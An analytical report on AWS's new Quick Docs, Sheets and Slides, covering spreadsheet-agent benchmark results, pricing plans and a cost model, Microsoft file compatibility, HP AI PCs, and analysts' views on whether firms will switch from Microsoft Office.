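There is much more evidence about agents that use spreadsheets, though none of it comes from Quick Sheets. *SpreadsheetBench*, an early test by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, contains 912 questions from online Excel forums. A typical question is how to extract part of the text from each cell in a column. The researchers tested each solution on an average of about three versions of the file, so a formula that worked on only one set of data would fail.

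Agents have almost mastered this test. GPT for Work, which sells one, reports a score of 92.5% in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*. Most of its agent's remaining mistakes were slips, such as leaving out the dollar sign that keeps a reference fixed when someone copies a formula. When the company reran 11 real failures, the agent succeeded on seven of them more than half the time. It can evidently do those seven tasks, but a user who asks only once may still get a wrong answer.

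*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has longer tasks, which are closer to what AWS promises. Finance experts removed sections from complete workbooks or inserted errors, and the agent had to restore the workbooks. The 321 tasks average about 12 sheets and almost 600 changed cells each. Chart tasks have their own marking scheme. In the other tasks, an agent passes only if every cell in the workbook matches the experts' version. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, scored 34.89%.

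In the financial modelling tasks, Opus 4.6 got about 90% of the required cells right but completed only 34% of the tasks without an error. In a task with 1,000 cells to fill, 90% accuracy would leave 100 wrong values. Because formulas draw on other cells, all 100 could come from one bad input, which a reviewer might need an hour to find but only a minute to correct.

The models were much worse at finding other people's mistakes. Opus 4.6 fully repaired only 12% of the workbooks in which experts had planted errors. The models were not told where the errors were or what kind to look for. The ten kinds included wrong signs, mismatched units and double counting, which was the mistake in the closed-deal example. Opus 4.6 corrected about 40% of the cells affected by double counting, and GPT-5.2 about 57%. No model scored much above 20% on formulas that showed an error message, often because the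 cause was on another sheet.

Most of Opus 4.6's failures happened because it had not looked at enough of the workbook or had changed the wrong cells. In a banking model, for example, it used the correct textbook formula for book value per share but referenced the wrong rows, and it got only 4.1% of the required cells in that task right. Quick's knowledge of a user's emails and projects would not help much with this kind of mistake, because the missing information is in the workbook.

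These results date from March 2026, and newer models are considerably better. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on building financial models that would take an expert at least five hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored about 24% on *SpreadsheetBench 2*, scored 53% on this benchmark. On 20 October Claude Fable 5.1 led with 77%, taking about half an hour and $15.93 per task. The score includes some partial credit, so it is not comparable with the stricter *SpreadsheetBench 2*, but the gap between the two models suggests the 35% record is well out of date.

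Even the leading model made many numerical mistakes. When it built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the number checks. Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it points to the right cells, even when one of them holds a wrong value. Errors spread furthest in long chains of calculation. Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of supplied data but 70% on models of debt-financed company takeovers, where nearly every figure depends on earlier ones. It therefore makes sense for a reviewer to check the inputs first, since correct formulas can still produce wrong totals.

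Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) measured consistency by giving 26 models the same 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents five times. The best model, Claude Opus 5, answered 54% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt must have been between 54% and 88%. It would be 88% if all the questions were equally hard for the model, and lower if some were harder than others.

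| Benchmark | Task | Best score | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Questions from Excel forums | 92.5% (GPT for Work) | The solution works on several versions of the file |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Building, repairing and charting business workbooks | 34.89% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | Every cell matches, except in chart tasks |
| AA-AnalystAgent | Questions about spreadsheets and documents | 54% (Claude Opus 5, August 2026) | Right on all five attempts |
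| Excel Modeling Benchmark, version 1 | Building financial models | 76.67% (Claude Fable 5.1, October 2026) | Matching cells in a template, partial credit from scratch |

Quick's likely score is unknown because AWS has not named its models. The choice of model makes a large difference to AWS's costs. On Vals AI's test, GPT-6 Luna scored 69%, about eight points below the leader, and cost $0.14 per task, less than 1% of what the leader cost.

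An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model, which supplies the tools and instructions for working in a file. *MBABench* concludes that this software matters more than the model's own ability, which supports AWS's argument that an editor designed for agents could improve their work. But building an assistant into the spreadsheet has not been enough. In the same test, the Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT produced worse spreadsheets than Claude's website, with inconsistent font colours and missing unit labels. In a smaller trial of 30 tasks, *SpreadsheetBench 2* found that Claude for Excel was the best of four spreadsheet products but scored only 15.4%. None of the four beat the leading models working through the researchers' own tools.

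Professional use may also require more than correct figures. In *SpreadsheetArena* (2026), which ranks 16 models by how much people prefer their spreadsheets, experts evaluated the finance spreadsheets and found that even highly ranked models did not reliably follow the field's conventions. Bankers, for example, use colours to separate typed-in assumptions from calculated results. A workbook without these colours takes longer to check, which reduces the time the agent saved.

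### Mistakes made by people

People are not very reliable with spreadsheets either. Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, reviewed audits of working spreadsheets in 2008 and found that 88% had errors. Even careful staff can produce this many faulty spreadsheets, because small error rates add up here too. If each formula has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a sheet with 100 formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

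Experts who write benchmarks make mistakes too. For *SpreadsheetBench 2*, two experts who had not written a task solved it independently, and the team revised the task if their answers differed from the original. Some tasks went through up to three rounds. GPT for Work proposed 21 corrections to the original SpreadsheetBench, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted four. A few of the agents' recorded failures are therefore probably due to errors in the answer key.

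Panko's 88% doesn't show that agents already make fewer mistakes than people. The audits covered finished spreadsheets of many kinds, while the benchmarks use difficult tasks with a known answer. Neither figure measures how large the errors were, and a misplaced colour matters much less than a deal counted twice. A company could make a more useful comparison by giving its analysts and an agent the same workbooks and measuring how far each final total is from the correct one.

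## Release dates, price, file formats and HP computers

AWS plans to open previews of Quick Sheets and Quick Slides in January 2027, CBS News reported, so customers can't try that comparison on Quick Sheets before then. AWS had begun rolling out the Quick Docs preview by 4 December 2026, according to Millward, but only to companies whose applications it accepts.

AWS has set no date for general availability, as GeekRadar points out. Honeycode never left beta, so a preview does not guarantee a finished product. The technology site KBY Technologies advises customers to expect limits and missing features. It also looked for the regions where the applications will run and found no mention of the UK or Europe (*AWS Quick Docs, Sheets and Slides*, 2026). A British firm that must keep its files in the country therefore cannot yet tell whether it may use the applications.

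### Quick's plans and prices

When AWS launched Quick in October 2025, it charged $20 or $40 per user per month, depending on the plan. Professional and Enterprise still cost that much, but AWS has since added other plans around them. The free and Plus plans date from April (AWS's *Start using Amazon Quick for free in minutes* (2026)), and Max, for heavy users, dates from September (AWS's *Introducing Amazon Quick Max* (2026)). AWS listed six plans on its pricing page in late November:

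| Plan | Price per user per month | Maximum users | Agent hours per user per month | Storage per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 1 | Not listed | 1 GB |
| Plus | $20, or $25 with monthly billing | 300 | Not listed | 10 GB |
| Max | $100, or $125 with monthly billing | 300 | Not listed; five times the usage of Plus | 50 GB |
| Essentials | $3 | No limit | 1 (3 until 31 January 2027) | 1 GB |
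| Professional | $20 | No limit | 8 | 25 GB |
| Enterprise | $40 | No limit | 18 | 50 GB |

The Essentials, Professional and Enterprise plans also carry a fee of $250 per month for each company account. AWS gives conflicting accounts of what the free plan includes. Its pricing page lists the desktop application but not the Microsoft 365 extensions, while its FAQ lists the extensions but not the application.

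An agent hour is an hour of Quick's working time. AWS counts it by the second while Quick is chatting, researching or making an Excel file, but not while the user reads the result. If Quick does several steps at once, a task that takes 15 minutes can use more than 15 minutes of the allowance. Users can choose among three modes, Fast, Balanced and Smart. The modes that reason more use up hours faster, but AWS does not list the rates. Time that Quick spends waiting for another program, such as Salesforce, usually counts too. A firm will therefore have to try Quick to find out how many reports or forecasts eight hours will cover.

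Extra agent hours cost $3 each. On the Essentials and Professional plans, users can't exceed the allowance until an administrator sets a limit on extra hours. On Enterprise, they can exceed it without limit unless an administrator sets one, so a firm on that plan should probably do so on the first day.

These charges make Essentials, the cheapest plan, better value than its single hour suggests. From February 2027, six hours a month on Essentials will cost $18 per user, less than a Professional licence. Professional becomes cheaper at just under seven hours, and Enterprise at just under fifteen. This comparison leaves out storage and features, and only Enterprise lets users build dashboards or use Quick Automate.

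AWS will most likely include Quick Docs, Quick Sheets and Quick Slides in some or all of its existing plans, but it isn't certain which. The pricing page did not list them a week before the announcement, and KBY Technologies found no separate price for them on the day of the announcement. An agent's work in a shared file would then probably use agent hours, since AWS counts these in the same way in the web version, the desktop application and the extensions. People's own typing probably would not use them. It is harder to predict whether suggestions that Quick makes without being asked would use agent hours, because AWS counts activity that a user starts, including a report scheduled for every morning, and no user starts these suggestions.

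### The yearly cost for a firm of 200 people

Suppose a firm of 200 people pays Microsoft $20 per user per month (an invented price), or $48,000 a year, for a plan with email and the office programs but no Copilot. Adding Quick Professional for everyone would cost another $48,000 a year for licences and $3,000 in account fees. The Plus plan would cost $48,000 with annual billing, Enterprise $99,000 and Essentials $10,200.

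If the firm replaced Microsoft, it would still need email from another supplier, assumed here to cost $5 per user per month. Some employees would also have to keep Excel or Word for files that Quick cannot handle. The table assumes that 20 people keep their Microsoft licences and email and the other 180 give them up.

| Yearly cost | Quick added to Microsoft 365 | Quick replacing most of Microsoft 365 |
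|---|---|---|
| Microsoft licences | $48,000 | $4,800 |
| Quick Professional | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| Email from another supplier | $0 | $10,800 |
| Total | $99,000 | $66,600 |

Replacing Microsoft's software with Amazon's saves the firm $32,400 a year compared with paying for both. But if the firm has 500 important workbooks and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends an hour checking each one, the checks cost $30,000, nearly all of the first year's saving. The firm would also have to replace Teams and its shared storage if it used them, and retrain its staff. If it kept Microsoft and bought no AI assistant, it would spend $18,600 a year less than if it switched.

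Heavier use would raise the bill in both cases. If everyone used 12 agent hours a month instead of 8, the extra hours would cost $28,800 a year.

A firm that wants to keep using Microsoft's programs can also buy Copilot, which would cost $43,200 to $57,600 a year at the usual discounts. Quick Professional's price is in the middle of that range, so the firm would have little reason to prefer either assistant on price alone. Essentials is much cheaper than both and includes the Microsoft 365 extensions, so it is more attractive for people who need an agent only occasionally.

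Replacing Microsoft's applications with Amazon's is hypothetical for now, because no firm should move all its files to applications in preview. AWS offers a trial of the Enterprise plan that waives all fees for 30 days for up to 25 users, but a trial account does not necessarily include access to the Quick Docs preview.

### Opening and saving Microsoft files

Quick can already make Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in the chat, but anyone switching to the new editors would also need them to work with existing files. For example, Quick Docs would have to open a contract that someone else wrote in Word, let people edit it and save it in a form that Word can open again. KBY Technologies found nothing about this in AWS's announcement or on its product page, and would test it before switching. No outside test is known for any of the three applications.

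Conversion is difficult because a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a compressed set of instructions for Microsoft's programs. Another program has to match each instruction to one of its own features, and approximate or leave out anything it can't match.

Layout often changes when a Word file is opened in another program because the file does not normally record where each line ends. Word calculates the line breaks from the font, margins and spacing when someone opens the file. If the other program lacks the font and uses one that is 3% wider, a 40-page report grows by about a page. A table may then split across two pages, and a reference to "the chart on page 12" may be wrong.

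Excel saves each formula together with its last result. A program that does not recognise a function in the formula can show an error or keep the last result as an ordinary number. The number is more dangerous because it is easy to miss and, like the results that agents typed over formulas, will not change when an input does. Quick Sheets' 500 functions should make both problems less common, though KBY Technologies considers them well short of Excel's full set of features, which includes much besides functions.

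Macros are the hardest part to convert. A macro is a small program stored in the file, usually written in Microsoft's language VBA, that gives commands to Excel or Word. A finance team might have one that copies figures from 30 branch workbooks into a monthly summary. To use it, another spreadsheet program would need to run VBA code and reproduce the parts of Excel that the macro controls. Otherwise the figures would open normally, but the button that starts the macro would do nothing. One of Quick's automations might do the same job, but someone would have to build and test it.

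Exporting from Quick is also difficult, because a forecast in Quick Sheets may be linked to the company's sales records, which a supplier using Excel cannot reach. The exported copy would probably contain the figures as they stood on the day of export. The notes on where each of the agent's edits came from might become comments or disappear.

A firm could test all this by importing a few of its own files, including a contract with tracked changes and a workbook with difficult formulas. It could make one edit in each, export them and compare them with the originals in Word and Excel. For the forecast, GeekRadar suggests changing one assumption, seeing which cells recalculate, and checking that the slide still labels the figure as annual revenue. Files that fail can stay in Word and Excel, since AWS also updated its Microsoft 365 extensions in November.

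### Quick on HP computers

AWS and HP will make Quick available on some AI PCs in 2027, according to Millward. AI PCs are computers with chips suited to running AI models. TechSpot columnist Bob O'Donnell writes that HP will include Quick on models with at least 32 GB of memory, which limits it to more expensive machines.

A model needs this much memory because its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, have to be in memory while it runs. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB if each parameter occupies one byte, which would leave little room on a 16 GB computer for Windows, a browser and a large workbook. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would reduce that to about 7 GB. These sizes are only examples, since it is not known which models Quick will run on HP's computers.

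The arrangement depends on hybrid inference, which runs some of an AI system's work on the user's computer and the rest in the cloud. According to O'Donnell, the user enters a request in the Quick application, and models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, interpret it. Quick then divides the work between models on the PC and in the cloud. If a manager asked for a summary of her call notes and a new contract clause based on them, the PC might write the summary and a larger cloud model might write the clause. In CBINEWS's *智能体AI PC将至* (2026), an article on AI PCs, Gerardo Delgado of the chipmaker Nvidia says the general rule is to use the local hardware when it is good enough and the cloud when a task needs a larger model.

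The companies expect this to save money on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces. According to TechSpot, AWS and HP say the PC will generate the vast majority of the tokens for many typical tasks. O'Donnell adds that most actions could continue without an internet connection. It is unclear how that would work if cloud models must interpret each request first.

Moving most of a task's tokens from the cloud to a PC may save a much smaller share of the cost. Suppose a task needs 100 tokens. A small cloud model could produce 90 of them at one unit of cost each, but the other 10 need a large model at ten units each. The whole task costs 190 units in the cloud. Moving the 90 easy tokens to the PC saves 90 units, or 47% of the cost.

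At current prices, most of this saving would also go to AWS. Customers pay for Quick's working time, not for tokens, and AWS charges the same for an agent hour on the desktop as on the web. A customer would benefit only if AWS charged less for work done on the PC or if local models finished it faster. Even if local work were free, an employee who buys five extra agent hours a month would save at most $15. Additional memory costing $300 would then take at least 20 months to pay for itself, and it never would for someone who stays within the monthly allowance.

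HP offers buyers a calculator for this kind of sum. Its product manager Brian Allen said a PC might pay for itself in nine months, but he was talking about a workstation for people who build and run large models and use far more tokens than most office workers. The analyst Jack Gold told CBINEWS that such calculators are useful for a rough assessment but contain many assumptions that may not suit every workplace. Memory prices could also lengthen the time a PC takes to pay for itself. HP's executives said in November that memory costs were still rising, although customers' interest in running AI locally had pushed shipments of AI PCs above expectations (Alspach, 2026, *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*).

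### Industry tools, Kiro and voice

In the same announcement, AWS opened a preview of a catalogue of agents, connectors, plugins and skills for seven industries: automotive, financial services, legal, life sciences, oil and gas, power and utilities, and telecommunications. Rahul Pathak, an AWS vice president, called the catalogue "a starting point" in an interview with Millward and expects AWS's partners to add much of the detail. His colleague Morris Singer said some lawyers were already building their own tools without professional developers. Thakkar also announced a voice mode for Quick and a connection between Quick and the coding tool Kiro.

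## Will companies switch? The arguments since the announcement

Frontier's *AWS Quick Adds AI-Native Docs, Sheets and Slides* (2026) points out that AWS has not formally presented Quick as a complete replacement for Microsoft Office. Frontier, a research site that shares its name with Microsoft's early access program, advises chief information officers to make two decisions separately: whether Quick Docs, Quick Sheets and Quick Slides should replace or supplement the programs employees write in, and whether AWS should run the agents that connect employees' work to the company's data. A firm could have AWS run the agents and still keep Word and Excel for everyone. Most of the argument since 30 November has been about replacing the programs, although much of Amazon's evidence is about the agents.

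### Amazon's case for new applications

Amazon's executives first argue that the existing tools are old. Thakkar writes that most are decades old and that many are "retrofitted to work with AI". He told Reuters that agents had improved enough to make this a good time for new tools. That explains the timing, as AWS had reportedly been considering an office suite since 2017. But the improvement also helps AWS's rivals, because an agent that is better at editing files is probably better at editing Word files too. Thakkar gave no measurement in either statement of how much the older programs hold agents back.

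Sivasubramanian told CNBC that Word was the wrong tool for working with agents. But before AWS had its own editors, he said in a speech quoted by Constellation Research that the trouble was "not any single tool per se" but "the space between them", with the information people need spread across Slack, email and a dashboard they haven't opened. If so, better connectors should help more than another word processor, which adds one more place to look. The two arguments are consistent only if the shared file brings that information together. Dotson has something like this in mind when he calls the document "a meeting place", but only colleagues who have Quick can use it that way.

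Garman said in a keynote that customers want to stay inside Quick, but Millward reports no figures with the claim. It is also about people who already like Quick. Someone who opens Quick twice a month and otherwise works in Excel has little reason to ask AWS for a spreadsheet program, so AWS would seldom hear from her.

Some customers have reported large time savings from the assistant. Propulse Lab, a marketing automation firm, cut the time it spends handling customer service by 80%, or an estimated 24,000 hours a year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Introduces Quick Suite, an ‘AI Teammate’ for Workplace*. But this was before Amazon sold an editor, so the firm's experience is a reason to buy Quick's agents and little evidence of how useful Quick Docs would be.

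The best evidence for the editors is their use inside Amazon, where more than 150,000 employees a month use the technology behind Quick Docs. TechSpot's *Amazon is taking on Microsoft Office with AWS Quick Docs, Sheets* (2026) questions the number because Amazon's employees are known for inflating their AI usage to climb an internal leaderboard. That sort of inflation would not raise the total much, since one person who sends a thousand needless requests still counts as one monthly user. But pressure to use AI could bring in people who would otherwise have stayed with Word.

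A bigger uncertainty is what counts as use. Amazon is known for starting meetings with everyone reading a memo in silence. If one employee writes the memo in the new editor and nine others open it, that could count as ten monthly users. At that ratio, 15,000 authors would account for the whole figure. The number of people who choose the editor when they start their own documents would be more useful.

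TechSpot also reports that Sivasubramanian acknowledged that Amazon still relies on many Microsoft tools, including Outlook, so the new editor has not fully replaced Microsoft's software even at Amazon. Outside customers may soon provide better evidence of whether companies will switch. According to Frontier, Bloomberg reported at the time of the announcement that some were already testing Quick Docs.

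### Analysts expect a slow change at most

According to Millward, the investment bank William Blair wrote in a 2 December report that replacing Microsoft's and Google's products could take time because the two companies are so entrenched. The bank also saw the new applications as a sign of AWS's ambition. TechSpot columnist Bob O'Donnell thinks a "wholesale shift" away from Microsoft Office is unlikely in most organisations, but he calls Quick an intriguing alternative for those that want to adopt AI faster.

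Neither view rules out a decent business for AWS. If 2% of Microsoft 365's 450 million business users took a $20-a-month Quick licence, AWS would earn about $2.2 billion a year. That is roughly twice what Amazon Connect, its one success in business applications, was earning in 2025. Microsoft might lose little if those customers also kept their Office licences. The direct income would still be less than 2% of AWS's 2025 revenue.

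Jason Wong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks small businesses might switch. This is plausible, since a firm of ten people has fewer old workbooks to check, can retrain everyone in an afternoon, and probably has no compliance department to satisfy.

Quick's prices make the small firm's choice more complicated. On the Professional plan, ten licences cost $200 a month and the account fee adds $250, for a total of $45 per person. A firm of 200 would pay $21.25 per person, because the same fee adds only $1.25 each. The Plus plan has no account fee and costs $20 per person with annual billing, so it suits a small firm much better. However, AWS has not confirmed that Plus will include the new applications.

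Small firms also have less control over the file formats they use. A supplier with ten employees usually has to send quotations in whatever format a large manufacturer asks for, and its accountant may well want Excel files too. The small businesses most likely to switch are therefore those that use their documents mainly in-house, or that send out PDFs nobody else needs to edit.

### Can agents work well enough in Word and Excel?

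Wong thinks it is an oversimplification to say that software has to be rebuilt for AI. The best evidence for his view is that Amazon's own extensions let Quick work inside Word and Excel.

Spreadsheet tests offer some support to both sides. Assistants built into Excel have done rather badly in them, which supports Amazon's complaint about "bolted-on" AI. But the leading models in *SpreadsheetBench 2* got their best results on ordinary Excel workbooks, using tools the researchers had made for them. So it may be enough to give agents better tools for handling the files companies already have.

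A new editor could still help with documents that need constant updating. Frontier describes the choice as one between files in which employees assemble information by hand and files in which agents retrieve data, propose changes and keep recurring work up to date. A letter that is sent to a customer once gains little from such an agent, but a weekly report on late deliveries could gain a good deal, because it has the same structure every Monday and uses the same databases. The agent could replace last week's figures and draft an explanation of any large change.

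Excel can already refresh a table from a database, though, and Quick can already write in Word. AWS has to show that doing both in one file saves enough to justify adopting another program. Frontier recommends trying this kind of recurring report and looking for a real advantage with no loss of formatting, review controls or ease of use. It does not consider having data in AWS's cloud a sufficient reason to move. That seems right, since connectors can bring the same data to an agent working in Word.

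AWS's strongest reason to build editors may have more to do with its own interests than with agents, since its extensions can do only what Microsoft allows. Quick Docs is therefore a sensible investment for AWS, but customers have no particular reason to care which company controls the editor if they get the same result from either.

In April The Next Web wrote that Amazon's new Connect products might fail if customers chose to add AI to the software they already use. The risk is greater for Quick Docs, because adding AI to Word is easy and Microsoft is eager to help. Many companies are already doing this. Copilot's paid seats doubled to more than 30 million in the first half of 2026.

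### Administration and compliance

Wong also raised governance features, the controls a company uses to decide who may use an agent, what data it can reach and what records it leaves. Large companies tend to care about these more than small ones. A bank may have to show a regulator who approved a figure in a report. A company facing a lawsuit has to preserve the relevant files and let its lawyers search them, and a second office suite adds another place they have to search.

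Agents give buyers more to check when choosing a suite. Buyers used to ask mostly whether a program could open their files, keep the formatting and let people work together. Frontier says they now also have to ask whose authority an agent acts under, what it can change, and whether a reviewer could later trace where the information came from and who approved it. It adds that a tracked edit does not prove that the source was reliable or that the agent should have had access to it. A salary figure could be correct, sourced and approved by a manager, and still not belong in the document.

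AWS has been adding controls of this kind. On 20 November, AWSInsider reported that administrators could apply feature restrictions and usage quotas to groups in a company's identity provider, the system through which employees sign in. An insurer, for example, could turn off a feature for all its contractors at once instead of one by one, and new contractors would get the same restriction when they joined the group.

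In September, AWS linked Quick to Microsoft Purview, so a company that already uses Purview to protect sensitive information can extend some of that protection to Quick. This makes Quick easier to add, but the company still depends on Microsoft for its data protection.

Amazon's own purchase of Microsoft 365 shows how much these features can matter. Missing controls delayed the rollout for about a year, though Amazon still chose Microsoft. But few customers could get Microsoft to rework its software, and the delay followed a serious break-in, so an ordinary company might have accepted the product as it was or bought another.

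Delays matter to AWS even when they end in a sale. A Morgan Stanley survey, which Millward summarises, found that governance, the state of a company's data and changes to established ways of working can all delay a project's return and hold up further spending. Pathak, the AWS vice president, similarly told Millward that adopting Quick is "not just about buying new tech" and that a company has to learn to operate differently. He was describing an opportunity for AWS's partners, who sell help with such changes at an additional cost to the customer.

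Good controls are therefore probably more important for getting a large company to consider Quick than for persuading it to choose Quick over Microsoft 365. Microsoft has had much longer to build its controls and to get customers' lawyers and auditors used to them.

### Does work start with the assistant or the document?

Dotson expects competition to depend on where people begin their day and on which platform "carries their context", meaning the information it holds about their projects, colleagues and earlier decisions. Kunnackal, who runs product management for Quick, told Dotson that someone reading a bug report, for example, should be able to start the repair from there without opening a second tool. With the connection to Kiro, a product manager could turn several customer complaints into a specification that a coding agent can use.

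Whether people start with an assistant or a document probably depends on the task. A manager preparing for a meeting doesn't yet know which files she needs, so it makes sense to ask an assistant first. If a customer emails her a Word contract with one clause marked, she will open the contract. Office work includes plenty of both kinds of task, and other people often decide which comes next.

Jukes of DXC, whose employees move between Copilot and Quick, told Millward that "no one has quite nailed the AI interface situation". His view deserves some weight because DXC has reasons to favour Quick. It is an AWS partner, and according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, it has built an internal adviser agent in Quick and planned to give Quick to more than 120,000 users. If a customer this committed still expects its staff to use Copilot for email, Garman's picture of people staying inside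 one program looks optimistic.

DXC also sets its employees goals for using AI and keeps raising them, from simple use to sustained sessions. Jukes said "it doesn't matter what you measure" as long as the standard keeps going up. The goals may help people get past their first hesitation, but they make usage a poor guide to what people prefer, because an employee with a target to meet will use Quick more whether or not it is the best place to write a document.

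The Morgan Stanley survey suggests that many companies expect to use several suppliers too. About half planned to mix their own and outside AI in most functions, and 60% had added a coding model while keeping the ones they had. Millward does not say how many companies were surveyed, so the exact percentages are hard to rely on. Morgan Stanley concludes that customers' choices of supplier are still open, which is more convincing for coding models than for office suites. Programmers can try a second model without moving their code, while a team that tries Quick Docs has to put its documents there.

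The survey also found that companies most often use AI for individual tasks, such as data analysis, reporting and coding, and are only beginning to automate longer processes. Quick Docs is more demanding to use, since several colleagues and their agents work on one file. Many companies may first want to get used to one person working with one agent, which they can do in the programs they already have.

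The context Quick stores could eventually keep people using it even if its editors are only average. Its knowledge graph becomes more useful as it records more of a user's work, and someone who leaves loses that history. Sivasubramanian called this accumulated momentum "one of your most valuable assets", according to Constellation Research. It also helps AWS keep customers, just as millions of old Excel files help Microsoft keep its own. But Copilot can draw on years of email and documents that many companies already keep in Microsoft 365, so Quick is far behind.

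### Earlier challengers to the leading office programs

Word and Excel were once the challengers. Lotus 1-2-3 was the leading spreadsheet in the 1980s, and WordPerfect was the leading word processor by the end of the decade. Both ran on DOS, the text-based operating system that most PCs used before Windows. Their makers were slow to produce good Windows versions, and Microsoft's programs overtook Lotus 1-2-3 and WordPerfect in the early 1990s.

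This is the best historical support for Amazon's argument, because a change in how people used computers displaced programs that had seemed permanent. Microsoft also worked hard to make switching easy. Excel could open Lotus files, and it still wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year because Lotus 1-2-3 did and Microsoft wanted the dates in people's workbooks to match. A new spreadsheet program that handles 1900 correctly will calculate some dates differently from Excel.

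Two things are different now. Microsoft owned Windows, the system users were moving to, whereas AWS is one of several companies that sell agents. The makers of Lotus 1-2-3 and WordPerfect were late to Windows, while Microsoft has been putting AI into Office for years.

Google's experience is more recent and less encouraging for AWS. Google has sold its online office programs to businesses since 2007, and for years they were better than Microsoft's at letting several people edit a file at once. Google built a large business this way, so a rival can succeed despite Office's position. But Microsoft added simultaneous editing to its own programs, and most of its customers got the feature without switching. Amazon itself chose Microsoft's cloud office suite for its employees in 2023.

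For several years, Google's main selling point was hard to find in Office. AWS, by contrast, announced its applications 13 days after Microsoft made Office in Copilot generally available.
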